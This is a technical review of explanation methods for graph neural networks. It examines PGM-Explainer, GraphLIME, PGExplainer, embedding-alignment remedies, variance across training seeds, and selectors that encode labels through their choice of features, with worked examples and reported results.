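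These arrows are not edges of the input graph, and they do not show the direction of the GNN's computation. PGM-Explainer can also forbid arrows out of the target. In the same example, this option reversed C→A and added two arrows, B→A and E→C, but left the blanket unchanged. Readers can therefore trust the set of nodes in the blanket more than the arrows.

Unlike a list of scores, the network can also provide conditional probabilities. In an explanation for node E, the probability of the predicted role was 47.2% with no information about the other nodes, and 65.8% given the state of node A.

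### What the guarantee covers

Vu and Thai prove that the variables left after the dependence tests include the target's whole Markov blanket. They also show that, as the number of samples grows without limit, the Bayesian network with the highest BIC has the same independence relations as the data. Both results assume that the sampled data has a perfect map, which is a Bayesian network whose structure implies exactly the independence relations in the data. Vu and Thai acknowledge that some distributions have no perfect map.

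The assumption can fail on a graph with two nodes. Their features are +1 and −1, so the average feature is 0. The GNN adds the features and predicts "balanced" if the total is between −0.5 and 0.5.

| Nodes altered | Total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | Balanced |
| First only | −1 | Unbalanced |
| Second only | 1 | Unbalanced |
| Both | 0 | Balanced |

If each node has a 50% chance of being altered, the prediction changes in half of the samples in which the first node is altered and in half of those in which it is not. The same holds for the second node. The pairwise tests therefore find no dependence, and PGM-Explainer discards both nodes, although together they determine the prediction. The dependence is exactly zero only at 50%, but close to that value it is weak, and a test on a few hundred samples could miss it.

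The algorithm also departs from the theorem by keeping only a fixed number of variables after the dependence tests. It keeps those that depend most strongly on the target, which can leave out part of the Markov blanket.

Even with a perfect map, the guarantee concerns only the sampled data, which are generated by altering node features while leaving the edges fixed. The data therefore contain no information about how the prediction would change if an edge were removed. Duval and Malliaros (2021), in *GraphSVX*, write that surrogate methods consider either node features or the graph's structure, never both. Even "structure" overstates what PGM-Explainer considers, since it ranks nodes by altering their features.

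In the usual form of BA-House, for example, all nodes have the same features, so replacing a node's features with the average changes nothing. Vu and Thai mention that they implemented other kinds of alteration, and their BA-House results presumably depend on one of these. Pereira and colleagues used each node's degree as its features, so the replacement does have an effect in their tests. But it removes only the node's recorded degree, and messages still pass along all of its edges.

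### GraphLIME scores features, not edges

*GraphLIME* (Huang, Yamada and colleagues, 2020) adapts LIME, a general method that fits a sparse linear model to a classifier's outputs near one input. It collects the nodes within a few steps of the target node (two in the experiments), their features, and the GNN's predictions for them. It then looks for features whose values tend to be similar between nodes with similar predictions and to differ between nodes with different predictions.

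For each feature k, GraphLIME builds a kernel matrix, a table of how similar each pair of nodes is in that feature:

K_k(i, j) = exp( −(x_k(i) − x_k(j))² / 2σ² )

The entry is 1 if nodes i and j have the same value and approaches 0 as their values move apart. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls. A matrix L does the same for the predictions. After centring and scaling all the matrices, GraphLIME solves this problem:

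minimise ½ ‖ L − Σ β_k K_k ‖² + ρ Σ β_k, with every β_k ≥ 0

The ρ term pushes most weights β to zero, and the features with the largest weights form the explanation. This procedure is called HSIC Lasso, after the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which measures both linear and nonlinear dependence. The problem is convex, so the solver can reach the global optimum.

Expanding the squared term shows what the method rewards. With D for the measured dependence between two variables and y for the predictions, it equals:

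½ Σ β_k β_m D(k, m) − Σ β_k D(k, y) + ½

GraphLIME favours features that depend strongly on the GNN's predictions and penalises dependence between selected features. This keeps explanations short, but it can also credit the wrong feature. Suppose two words occur in exactly the same papers in a node's neighbourhood, and the GNN uses only the first. Their kernel matrices are identical, so the objective depends only on the sum of their weights and can't distinguish between the two words. Removing one word and querying the GNN again would show which one the GNN uses, but GraphLIME doesn't do this.

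GraphLIME also gives edges no score. Huang and colleagues write the GNN as a function of a node's own features, although its prediction for a node also depends on the surrounding nodes. On BA-House, where all nodes have the same features, every feature's kernel matrix contains only ones. Centring turns these ones into zeros, so GraphLIME has nothing to select. Huang and colleagues left structural explanations to future work. Toyokuni and Yamada (2023), in *Structural Explanations for Graph Neural Networks using HSIC*, call the omission a major limitation. Yamada also co-wrote the GraphLIME paper.

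The evidence is better for features. Huang and colleagues added 10 random features to two citation networks, Cora and Pubmed, where each node is a paper and its features record the words it contains. GraphLIME and GNNExplainer almost never selected the random features, while LIME usually selected one to four of them.

In another test, they marked 30% of the features as untrustworthy and labelled a prediction untrustworthy if the target GNN changed it when those features were removed. This label comes from the target GNN, so the test bears on faithfulness. Simulated users then judged whether to trust each prediction, using an explanation made up of 10 features. For one type of GNN on Cora, their F1 score was 95.3% with GraphLIME, 89.3% with LIME and 77.6% with GNNExplainer.

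However, the comparison with GNNExplainer is unequal. GNNExplainer's users rejected a prediction if the explanation included at least one untrustworthy feature, which would happen 97% of the time with 10 features picked at random. Users of GraphLIME and LIME rejected a prediction only if the output of a linear approximation changed when the untrustworthy features were removed. GraphLIME's six-point lead over LIME is therefore the fairer measure.

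### Why a linear surrogate can misjudge edges

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*, show that GNNs respond to edges in a different way than to features. Their result concerns convolutional GNNs with ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. With two layers, such a GNN computes:

F(X, A) = ReLU( N(A) · ReLU( N(A) X W₀ ) · W₁ )

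X holds the node features, N(A) is the scaled adjacency matrix, and W₀ and W₁ are learned weights. Within a region of inputs where no ReLU switches on or off, each ReLU just multiplies by 1 or 0. F is then linear in the features if the graph is fixed, because every other factor is constant. If the features are fixed instead, F contains products of edge weights because N(A) appears twice, so the effect of one edge depends on which others are present. Only a single-layer GNN avoids these products.

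A linear surrogate can therefore match the GNN's response to features exactly, but only within such a region, which is usually tiny. An exact match is not guaranteed for the response to edges.

A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose an account in a payment network has edges to two known fraudsters, and the GNN flags it if at least one of these edges is present. With e₁ and e₂ equal to 1 for a present edge and 0 for a missing one, the GNN's score is:

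F = 1 − ReLU(1 − e₁ − e₂)

A least-squares fit to the four possible combinations gives the surrogate 0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂. A second GNN, F = ReLU(e₁ + e₂ − 1), flags the account only if both edges are present. Its surrogate is −0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂.

| Edges present | Either suffices: GNN | Either suffices: surrogate | Both needed: GNN | Both needed: surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
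| One | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.75 |

Each edge scores 0.5 in both cases. Yet removing one edge from the full graph has no effect on the first GNN and reverses the decision of the second. The surrogates differ only in their constant, which an explanation made of edge scores leaves out. Fitting the surrogate to much smaller changes does not solve the problem. The first GNN's score is flat around the full graph, so both edges would score zero, as if neither mattered. (The nonlinearity here comes from a ReLU that switches, which can happen even with one layer. The products in deeper GNNs add to it.)

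A Bayesian network can represent this case because its probability table can encode a prediction that changes only if both causes are absent. PGM-Explainer could do this for the features of two nodes, but it would need enough samples in which both are altered. If each node has a 10% chance of being altered, both are altered in about 8 of 800 samples.

Toyokuni and Yamada tested a similar case on trained GNNs. Each graph consisted of two connected rings, and its label was positive if at least one ring had a hub, a central node linked to the rest of the ring. Their extension of GraphLIME, StGraphLIME, removes random nodes, queries the GNN and uses HSIC Lasso to select the nodes whose presence matters. On graphs with two hubs, its top two nodes were both hubs in 75% to 83% of cases, depending on the version. GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX, a search method, never ranked both hubs in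 the top two. SubgraphX ranked at least one hub there 94% of the time, but it returns only connected subgraphs, so it could not select both hubs, which are not adjacent.

Even when StGraphLIME finds both hubs, it doesn't show that either alone would be enough, because it gives each node its own weight, as the linear surrogate does for edges. Removing nodes also creates out-of-distribution inputs, which Toyokuni and Yamada acknowledge can make explanations misleading.

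How much the linear form matters in practice varies. Wang and colleagues compared a fitted linear surrogate with a nonlinear one of their own, KEC, which includes products of edges. They perturbed the graph and measured the average squared difference between the change in the surrogate's output and the change in the target's. With each edge facing a 50% chance of removal, the results were as follows (lower is better):

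| Dataset | Linear surrogate | KEC |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Citeseer, another citation network | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| BA-House | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The linear surrogate did better on BA-House, even though the target there had three layers. With milder changes to the edge weights, the two tied on that dataset. A linear surrogate can therefore miss the effect of edges, but the theorem does not quantify how much. A result on BA-House also may not hold on real graphs.

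### What the one-hop protocol had hidden

PGM-Explainer's most impressive result on real data was for the Bitcoin-Alpha trust network. Vu and Thai reported that 84.8% of the top five accounts in its explanations were correct, compared with 30.7% for GNNExplainer. Pereira and colleagues noticed that the evaluation considered only accounts one step from the target, although the GCN had three layers, so accounts up to three steps away could affect its predictions. They repeated the test with those accounts included.

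| Explainer | Top-5 precision, one hop | Top-5 precision, three hops |
|---|---|---|
| PGM-Explainer | 84.8% | 51.8% |
| GNNExplainer | 81.2% | 70.9% |
| PGExplainer | 79.5% | 69.5% |

DnX lost only half a point. On Bitcoin-OTC, a similar network, PGM-Explainer fell from 80.8% to 47.4%.

The restriction helped so much because of how Vu and Thai scored explanations. They counted an account as wrong if it had not rated the target or had rated it negatively, so only direct raters could be right. Limiting the candidates to direct neighbours therefore removed most of the possible wrong answers. With this restriction, GNNExplainer came within four points of PGM-Explainer, so most of the original lead probably did not come from the Bayesian network. The two papers must also have differed in some other way, since GNNExplainer reached 70.9% even with three hops.

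The fall alone does not show that PGM-Explainer became less faithful, because the rule counts an account two or three steps away as wrong even if it influenced the GCN. But the other explainers were scored by the same rule and lost only about 10 points, while PGM-Explainer lost 33.

One likely cause is the number of statistical tests. A neighbourhood can contain thousands of nodes, and a test with a 5% error rate would wrongly select about 50 of every 1,000 irrelevant ones. Toyokuni and Yamada warn that their own method can produce such false positives when there are many nodes and few perturbed graphs. They estimate that covering every pair among 20 nodes takes 760 perturbed graphs, and covering every set of three takes 9,120. PGM-Explainer used 1,000 samples for each Bitcoin network in the original experiments.

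The size of the drop is also somewhat uncertain. The one-hop figures for PGM-Explainer are identical to those in the original paper, which suggests that Pereira and colleagues copied them. To save computation, they also tested only 500 nodes at three hops, compared with 2,000 at one hop.

A second weakness of PGM-Explainer is that it can be much less accurate for one type of GNN than for another. In tests on BA-House, it recovered 97.9% of the planted motif's nodes for a GCN but only 60.2% for a graph isomorphism network (GIN). On BA-Bottle, the figure fell from 97.5% to 55.7%, while on Tree-Grids the two were similar (86.8% and 85.0%). The GIN classified BA-House nodes almost as accurately as the GCN did, so poor predictions are unlikely to be the reason for the gap on that dataset.

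The surrogate may have failed to capture how the GIN works, or the GIN may have relied on something other than the whole house. The planted motif is not enough to determine which. A steady score across GNNs does not show that an explainer is faithful either. DnX scored 99.0% for the same GIN, but the walk-weight control would score at least as high regardless of what the GNN did.

### Generalising too far, and the case for query access

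Kamal, Vincent and colleagues argue in *Improving the quality of rule-based GNN explanations* that surrogates such as GraphLIME and PGM-Explainer can mislead because users tend to generalise a local explanation beyond its neighbourhood. This would be a problem even if the surrogate were perfect. In the fraud example, an accurate explanation for the account with two suspicious edges would be that removing one doesn't change the prediction. A user who applied this to an account with only one such edge would be wrong, even though the GNN applies the same rule to both accounts.

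The main argument for local surrogates is that they need only query access, which means submitting inputs and seeing the outputs. Pereira and colleagues point out that PGExplainer needs the target GNN's hidden activations as well as the gradients that GNNExplainer uses. An outside auditor may not have access to either. Some GNN software also does not accept the fractional edges that GNNExplainer uses, which is why Vu and Thai could not run it on a GNN that classified images of handwritten digits. They could run PGM-Explainer, and ten people rated its explanations above those of two alternatives, though such ratings measure plausibility.

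A user with query access to the target GNN does not need a surrogate and could instead blank out one node at a time and watch the GNN's score. Toyokuni and Yamada compared this approach with StGraphLIME on a synthetic task with sequences of three graphs. Blanking out nodes found the planted ones with a precision of 0.61, while StGraphLIME reached 0.77 to 0.80, so fitting a surrogate improved precision on this task. Fitting a surrogate can also be slow, and Pereira and colleagues left PGM-Explainer out of their Pubmed results because a single explanation could take up to an hour.

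## PGExplainer, which trains a second network to choose edges

PGExplainer trains one selector on many predictions and reuses it for new ones, whereas PGM-Explainer and GraphLIME fit a new model to every prediction. The selector gives each edge a probability of belonging to the explanation. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method as a faster alternative to GNNExplainer.

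PGExplainer uses the target GNN to evaluate every candidate mask while the selector is learning, so it avoids the kind of distillation error that affects DnX. Its errors come from limits on the masks the selector can produce and from a training loss that very different masks can satisfy.

### From node embeddings to edge probabilities

The target GNN first computes its usual vector for each node, the node's embedding z. For an edge between nodes i and j, the selector takes the embeddings of both nodes and returns a score ω:

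graph classification: ω(i, j) = MLP[ z(i), z(j) ]

node classification, for a prediction about node v: ω(i, j) = MLP[ z(i), z(j), z(v) ]

An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain neural network without message passing. The second formula includes z(v) because an edge can matter to one node's prediction but not to another's. In the original experiments, each embedding had 20 numbers and the MLP had one hidden layer of 64 units, so the version for graphs had about 2,700 weights. GNNExplainer would need a separate mask weight for each of the 266,894 edges in MUTAG.

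The score corresponds to a probability θ = 1 / (1 + e^(−ω)). An edge with a score of 2 has a probability of 0.88, and one with a score of −2 has a probability of 0.12. Training requires sample subgraphs drawn with these probabilities, but gradients cannot pass through a yes-or-no choice. PGExplainer therefore replaces the choice with a continuous weight:

m(i, j) = σ( [ log u − log(1 − u) + ω(i, j) ] / τ )

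Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, σ is the logistic function that also turns ω into θ, and τ is a setting called the temperature. As τ approaches zero, m becomes 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise. Higher temperatures give fractional weights.

Luo and colleagues found that fairly high temperatures worked well, and lowered the temperature τ from 5 to 2 during training. At a temperature of 5, an edge with a probability of 0.88 has a median weight of only 0.60, while an edge with a probability of 0.12 has a median weight of 0.40. At a temperature of 2, the medians are 0.73 and 0.27. While the explainer trains, the target GNN therefore always receives the whole graph with uneven fractional weights, rather than a clean subgraph. As with GNNExplainer, this input is out of distribution.

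The loss compares the target's output on each masked graph with its output on the original:

loss = − Σ over graphs, average over samples, Σ over classes c of [ p(c | G) · log p(c | masked G) ] + penalties

The penalties, as in GNNExplainer, favour small masks and weights near 0 or 1. If the target gives two classes the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) on the full graph and (0.6, 0.4) on a masked one, that sample contributes 0.55 to the loss, compared with 0.33 for a perfect match. The loss does not use the true label. Gradients pass back through the target GNN, but training changes only the selector's weights. To explain a new prediction, the trained selector scores every edge in one pass, and the user keeps the edges with the highest scores.

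### One set of weights for every graph

In graph classification, the selector receives only the embeddings of an edge's two end nodes. With a three-layer GNN, each embedding covers three steps around its node. Two edges whose end nodes have matching embeddings therefore always get the same score, even if one is decisive for its graph's prediction and the other is irrelevant because of something farther away.

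Suppose that edges with the same embeddings occur in 100 training graphs. In 70 of these graphs, dropping the edge raises the loss by 1. In the other 30, keeping it raises the loss by 1, because it counts against the prediction. A nitro group could play both parts, as the main reason for one molecule's classification and as contrary evidence in a molecule that the GNN labels harmless. Separate masks would keep the edge in 70 graphs and drop it in 30. With one shared probability θ, the expected total loss is:

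70(1 − θ) + 30θ = 70 − 40θ

This is lowest at θ = 1, so the selector keeps the edge in every graph and is wrong in 30 of them. An average score over the dataset could still look good, but the errors would fall on the unusual predictions, which are often the ones a user wants explained.

A mask trained on one graph can fit accidental features of that graph. Sharing weights makes this less likely because the same selector has to work across many graphs. When Luo and colleagues trained selectors on between 1 and 30 instances, scores against the planted motif rose and varied less as the number of instances increased.

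The researchers also compared PGExplainer with GNNExplainer on a mutagenic molecule. GNNExplainer highlighted the carbon rings and part of an NO₂ group, while PGExplainer highlighted both NO₂ groups. They judged PGExplainer's explanation correct because carbon rings occur in both mutagenic and non-mutagenic molecules and so cannot distinguish them. But this argument is about the dataset, and a GNN with 87% accuracy on MUTAG could still be using the rings in some molecules. Only a test on the GNN could rule that out.

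*Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020) describes this pooling of instances as a "global" view of the GNN. In the NeurIPS meta-review, the reviewers objected to the word and asked for a different description, as well as assurance that others could reproduce the work. PGExplainer has shared weights, but its output is still a set of edges for one prediction, not a rule that describes the whole GNN.

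### Edges chosen independently

To keep the search manageable, Luo and colleagues assume that each edge enters the explanation independently, given the scores:

P(subgraph) = product of θ for each edge kept × product of (1 − θ) for each edge dropped

The selector can give two related edges similar probabilities, but it cannot express "both or neither" or "one of the two". Suppose that a prediction needs two edges together, that losing the prediction costs 1, and that the size penalty is 0.3 per edge. The expected loss is then:

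1 − θ₁θ₂ + 0.3(θ₁ + θ₂)

The loss is 0.6 with both edges and 1 with neither, so the better explanation contains both. But raising θ₁ lowers the loss only if θ₂ is above 0.3, because the first edge is useless without the second. Gradient descent therefore reaches the better explanation if both probabilities start at 0.5, but drops both edges if they start at 0.2. If the selector instead kept both edges with probability q and neither otherwise, the expected loss would be 1 − 0.4q, and gradient descent would lower it from any starting point.

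The difficulty grows with the size of the pattern. If a prediction needs all six edges of a house and each has a probability of 0.5, then for any one edge, the other five are all present in only about 3% of samples. Fractional weights reduce this problem, because the target GNN's output may change gradually as the edge weights increase together. But the selector then depends on the GNN giving sensible outputs for graphs unlike its training data.

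Scoring edges independently can also produce a poor explanation when the user keeps only the highest-scoring edges. For example, a graph may contain two houses in identical surroundings, either of which is enough for the prediction. Corresponding edges in the two houses then have equal scores. If the user keeps six edges, the selection will normally mix edges from both houses and include neither house in full.

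Luo and colleagues propose an optional penalty that encourages edges that share a node to have similar weights. On a noisy version of BA-House, the penalty produced a connected explanation for the one prediction they show, but they left it out of their main comparisons. The penalty affects only training, so the trained selector still scores each edge separately. Connectedness is also the wrong goal for some predictions, such as those on Toyokuni and Yamada's graphs with two separate hubs.

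### Several subgraphs can preserve one prediction

The loss would be ambiguous even if the selector had none of these limits. *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2023) points out that several subgraphs of the same graph can lead the target GNN to the same output. A loss that depends only on the output cannot distinguish the subgraph the GNN relied on from the others.

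One example is a GNN that classifies the sentiment of sentences, with words as nodes and grammatical links as edges. One sentence, labeled positive, is about a film that won't win any Academy Awards but will win some hearts. GNNExplainer selected "definitely win some hearts" in one run and "win academy awards" in another. The second phrase sounds positive by itself, but the full sentence negates it. A fragment can therefore preserve a prediction for a reason that does not apply to the original input.

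Zhao and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. The fragment may be so unlike the training data that the GNN's output on it is unreliable, or the GNN may extract different features from the fragment than from the full graph and still predict the same class. They expect both problems to be worse for GNNs that perform poorly.

Their remedy compares the GNN's internal embeddings as well as its outputs. They collect embeddings from other graphs in the dataset, group them into about 20 clusters, and use the cluster centres a₁, a₂, … as anchors. The distances from an embedding h to these anchors describe its position:

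s(h) = ( ‖h − a₁‖, ‖h − a₂‖, … )

new loss = old loss + λ · Σ ‖ s(h on full graph) − s(h on masked graph) ‖²

The sum runs over the GNN's layers and the relevant nodes, or over pooled embeddings in graph classification. The anchors serve as reference points, so the comparison accounts for where real graphs lie in the embedding space. A simpler version compares the embeddings directly. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023), the journal version, also tests a Gaussian mixture, which describes an embedding by its probability of belonging to each cluster.

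The table shows PGExplainer's results. AUC is the area under the ROC curve against the reference explanation, in percent. In Infection, a node's label is its distance from the nearest infected node, and the reference is the shortest path. The last two rows show how much the top six edges differed between runs, where lower is better.

| Measure | PGExplainer | With anchors | With Gaussian mixture |
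|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, BA-House | 96.9 | 98.7 | 99.2 |
| AUC, Tree-Grids | 92.7 | 94.7 | 96.4 |
| AUC, Infection | 89.6 | 91.6 | 92.5 |
| AUC, MUTAG | 83.7 | 94.5 | 95.9 |
| Difference between runs, Tree-Grids | 1.38 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Difference between runs, MUTAG | 3.42 | 1.86 | 1.15 |

The difference between runs appears to count a replaced edge twice, since for GNNExplainer it exceeds 1 even when each explanation has a single edge. If so, two runs of plain PGExplainer on MUTAG differed in about 1.7 of the six edges, and the Gaussian version reduced this to about 0.6. However, consistency does not guarantee faithfulness. For example, the walk-weight control from the DnX experiments gives the same answer every time without using the target GNN.

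A test with a deliberately biased GNN is more informative. Zhao and colleagues built each graph from a base (a tree, ladder or wheel) and a motif (a ring, house or grid), with the motif as the label. In one version of the dataset, bases and motifs were paired at random. In the other, each motif tended to occur with a particular base, so a GNN could often predict the label from the base. The GNN trained on the biased version correctly classified 99.4% of graphs with the same bias but only 76.5% of the randomly paired ones, which shows that it relied partly on the base.

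An explainer should highlight the motif less for the biased GNN than for the unbiased one. Plain PGExplainer did the opposite, which hid the bias. Its AUC against the motif was 0.711 for the unbiased GNN and 0.748 for the biased one. With alignment, the AUC was 0.795 for the unbiased GNN and 0.266 for the biased one, which exposed the bias.

The test does not establish that 0.266 is the right value. The biased GNN still did far better than chance on randomly paired graphs, so it must also have used the motif. Zhao and colleagues report no repeats with other GNNs. Too much alignment could also make explanations worse, because embeddings contain information that the final prediction does not use. On Tree-Grids and MUTAG, increasing λ improved the explanations at first and then made them worse.

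The theoretical argument for alignment is weaker than the experiments. Zhao and colleagues derive it from a new objective, the information shared by the graph G, the explanation S and the prediction Y:

I(G; S; Y) = I(S; Y) + I(G; S) + H(S | G, Y) − H(S)

Here I is shared information and H is uncertainty. The first term on the right is the old objective, and the second is the basis for alignment. They neglect the last two terms because those terms depend closely on the permitted size of the explanation. But the prediction Y depends only on the graph G, so once G is known, Y provides no further information about S, and H(S | G, Y) equals H(S | G). By definition, I(G; S) is H(S) − H(S | G). The last three terms therefore cancel, and the new objective is identical to the old one. Support for alignment comes instead from the experiments, particularly the one with the biased GNN.

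### The original results

Luo and colleagues reported in 2020 that PGExplainer improved on the best alternative by up to 24.7% in graph classification and 13.0% in node classification. These are relative gains in AUC, calculated by comparing explanations with planted motifs or known chemical groups, so they measure plausibility. For MUTAG, the researchers scored only the mutagenic molecules, because the others have no reference explanation.

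They also reported that PGExplainer was up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer at explaining a new prediction. This figure leaves out the time spent training PGExplainer's selector but includes all of GNNExplainer's optimisation, which has to run again for each prediction. The comparison is reasonable for someone with thousands of predictions to explain, but not for someone with only a few.

The accuracy results come from training one GNN per dataset and running PGExplainer on it ten times. The reported variation therefore reflects the selector's random starting weights and samples. It does not show how well PGExplainer would work on another GNN trained the same way.

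### Ten GNNs instead of one

In *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, Zhuomin Chen, Luo and colleagues changed this procedure by training a new GNN, and then a new explainer on it, for each of ten random seeds. Benzene, Alkane-Carbonyl and Fluoride-Carbonyl are sets of molecules with known chemical groups as reference explanations. Each entry below gives the mean AUC, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its standard deviation. The paper proposes retraining the GNN as a remedy, but these figures are for the unmodified explainers.

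| Dataset | PGExplainer on GCNs | PGExplainer on GINs | GNNExplainer on GCNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2motifs | 0.672 ± 0.326 | 0.756 ± 0.315 | 0.515 ± 0.107 |
| MUTAG | 0.533 ± 0.272 | 0.489 ± 0.246 | 0.707 ± 0.086 |
| Benzene | 0.541 ± 0.204 | 0.617 ± 0.260 | 0.604 ± 0.029 |
| Alkane-Carbonyl | 0.778 ± 0.237 | 0.495 ± 0.259 | 0.650 ± 0.042 |
| Fluoride-Carbonyl | 0.784 ± 0.031 | 0.678 ± 0.088 | 0.640 ± 0.018 |

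On MUTAG, PGExplainer's average for GCNs is close to chance (0.5), and GNNExplainer's is higher. PGExplainer still has the higher average on BA-2motifs, but its standard deviation there is 0.326, so the average of ten runs has a standard error of 0.10.

With a spread this large, the average does not describe a typical run. For example, six runs at 0.94 and four at 0.27 would give the same mean as the BA-2motifs result and almost the same standard deviation. The actual scores may be distributed differently, but at least one must be below 0.5, because ten scores between 0.5 and 1 with a mean of 0.672 could have a standard deviation of at most about 0.25. In any run that scored below 0.5, PGExplainer ranked the motif's edges below the other edges more often than above them.

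Someone who trains one GNN and one selector gets a single draw from this distribution. They could check the result against a planted motif, but real data usually has no such reference, and an explanation from a bad run looks as definite as one from a good run. Training several selectors on the same GNN would show whether they disagree, although they could also agree on the wrong edges.

Choosing the run that best preserves the target's predictions may not help much either. In the same paper, Chen and colleagues report a Fidelity− of 0.037 ± 0.023 for PGExplainer on BA-2motifs, using a version of the score designed to reduce the effect of out-of-distribution inputs. This score varies far less than the AUC. The runs with a low AUC may have found other subgraphs that preserve the prediction, as Zhao and colleagues' argument would suggest, or the score may not be sensitive enough to distinguish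 good selections from bad ones.

### Whether the GNN or the explainer varies

Chen and colleagues changed the seed because they had noticed that GNNs with different starting weights differ in robustness. Their GCNs had an average test accuracy of 93.4% on BA-2motifs, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points, and 77.1% on MUTAG. The GNNs that Luo and colleagues explained had learned these tasks better, with accuracies of 100% and 87%.

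Zhao and colleagues' results also suggest that the GNN matters. Over five runs, apparently on one GCN per dataset, PGExplainer's AUC on MUTAG had a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Chen and colleagues used a new GCN for each run and found a standard deviation of 27.2 points. The two experiments differ in other ways, including embedding size, so the change of GNN may not explain the whole gap.

But differences between GNNs cannot fully explain PGExplainer's spread, because GNNExplainer's was much smaller under the same ten-seed procedure. The comparison means little on BA-2motifs, where GNNExplainer's average was close to chance, but on MUTAG it averaged 0.707 with a standard deviation of only 0.086. PGExplainer may be more sensitive because it takes the GNN's embeddings as input, while GNNExplainer adjusts its mask directly. The GNN's accuracy is not a reliable guide to PGExplainer's spread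 either. On Fluoride-Carbonyl, the GCNs' test accuracy varied by 5.3 points, slightly more than on BA-2motifs, yet PGExplainer's AUC varied by only 0.031.

The GitHub page for *PGExplainer* links to a reproduction report with code by Lars Holdijk and warns that the reproduction used different GCN models from the original. A difference in scores between the two could therefore come from the GCNs, the new implementation of the explainer, or both.

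An experiment with several selectors for each of several GNNs would separate the sources of variation. With ten of each, it would take 100 runs per dataset, and the variance would split into two parts:

total variance = variance between the GNNs' average scores + average variance between selectors on the same GNN

The original experiment provides only the second part, the variance between selectors trained on the same GNN, and only for one GNN. The ten-seed experiment provides only the total variance, which is 0.326², or 0.106, for GCNs on BA-2motifs. If selectors on the same GNN had a standard deviation of 0.10, they would account for 0.010 of the total, or about 9%, and differences between GNNs would account for the rest. Giving every selector the same seed would not separate the two parts, because the numbers in an embedding have different meanings in each GNN.

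Variation between GNNs could still come from the selector, which may learn badly from some GNNs' embeddings. It could also reflect real differences in what the GNNs use. BA-2motifs has only two classes, so a GNN could learn to detect houses and assign every other graph to the ring class. For a graph with a ring, a faithful explanation of that GNN would not highlight the ring, so a low AUC would not mean the explanation was wrong. On MUTAG, Chen and colleagues found that a GCN could remain accurate when they gave the reference groups low weights and the rest of the molecule high weights, so the GCN may not have needed those groups.

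The remaining step is to measure what each GNN depends on without using PGExplainer. BA-2motifs suits this test unusually well because a house is a five-node ring plus an edge between the shoulders. Removing that edge makes a house graph resemble the ring class, so the input is still similar to the GNN's training data. If the GNN's prediction changes, it depends on that edge, and a selector that ranks the edge low has misrepresented the GNN.

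## Explainers that reveal the answer by what they select

PGExplainer trains its selector against a fixed target GNN. Several explainers for images, text and tables instead train the selector together with a second network, the predictor, which must predict the label from the selected items alone. The two networks can then learn a code in which the choice of items reveals the class, even though the items themselves contain no evidence about it.

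### A code made of two edges

In one version of BA-2motifs, half of the graphs contain a house and half contain a five-node ring. Every graph also contains edge A, which joins two red nodes, and edge B, which joins two blue nodes, so neither edge is evidence for a class.

The selector receives the full graph, so it can determine the class itself. Suppose it keeps only A when the graph contains a house and only B when the graph contains a ring.

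| Edge | Probability of a house if the graph contains the edge | Probability of a house if the selector kept the edge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 |

A predictor that trains alongside the selector can learn the last column and classify every graph correctly, as could a person who had seen a few masks with their labels. If the training loss adds a penalty of 0.1 per edge, the penalty is 0.1 for this mask, but 0.6 for a mask with the whole house motif and 0.5 for one with the whole ring. The loss therefore favours a mask that encodes the label over one that contains the evidence for it.

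This behaviour is called encoding. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines it in terms of conditional dependence. In the example, edge A looks the same in every graph, but the class depends on whether the selector kept it.

### Why joint training favours the code

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that such a code can be the best solution to the training problem. In the methods they studied, the selector and predictor together maximise:

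average of [ log q(y | kept features) − λ · R(number of features kept) ]

Here q is the probability the predictor gives to the correct label y, and R is a penalty that grows with the number of features. Their lemma states that the optimal selector never keeps more than one feature if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes.

The proof counts masks. With D features, the number of different masks that keep at most n of them is:

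C(D, 0) + C(D, 1) + … + C(D, n)

For n = 1 there are 1 + D possible masks, enough to give every class its own. The predictor can then recover every label from the mask, so keeping more features adds to the penalty without improving the prediction. MNIST images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels, which gives 785 masks of at most one pixel, and only ten are needed to identify the digits. If the labels are uncertain, each mask can stand for a set of class probabilities instead. Masks of up to two pixels allow 307,721 such sets.

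To detect encoding, Jethani and colleagues built EVAL-X, an evaluator network trained on randomly masked inputs. Each feature has a 50% chance of being kept, whatever the input, so the mask contains no information about the label and the evaluator can learn only from the features' values. It then predicts labels from inputs masked by the selector. An evaluator trained on the selector's own masks would not work, because it could learn how those masks encode the label.

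Their explainer, REAL-X, applies the same principle to training. Its predictor learns from randomly masked inputs, and the selector then has to find features that this predictor can use. They compared REAL-X on MNIST with two existing methods, L2X and INVASE, and with BASE-X, a control that resembles REAL-X but trains the predictor and selector jointly.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
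|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |

L2X identified the digit from a single pixel, but under EVAL-X its accuracy was little better than guessing among ten digits. BASE-X signalled some digits, such as 1 and 7, by selecting only a few pixels or none. INVASE chose nearly the same pixels for every digit, so its low score probably has another cause.

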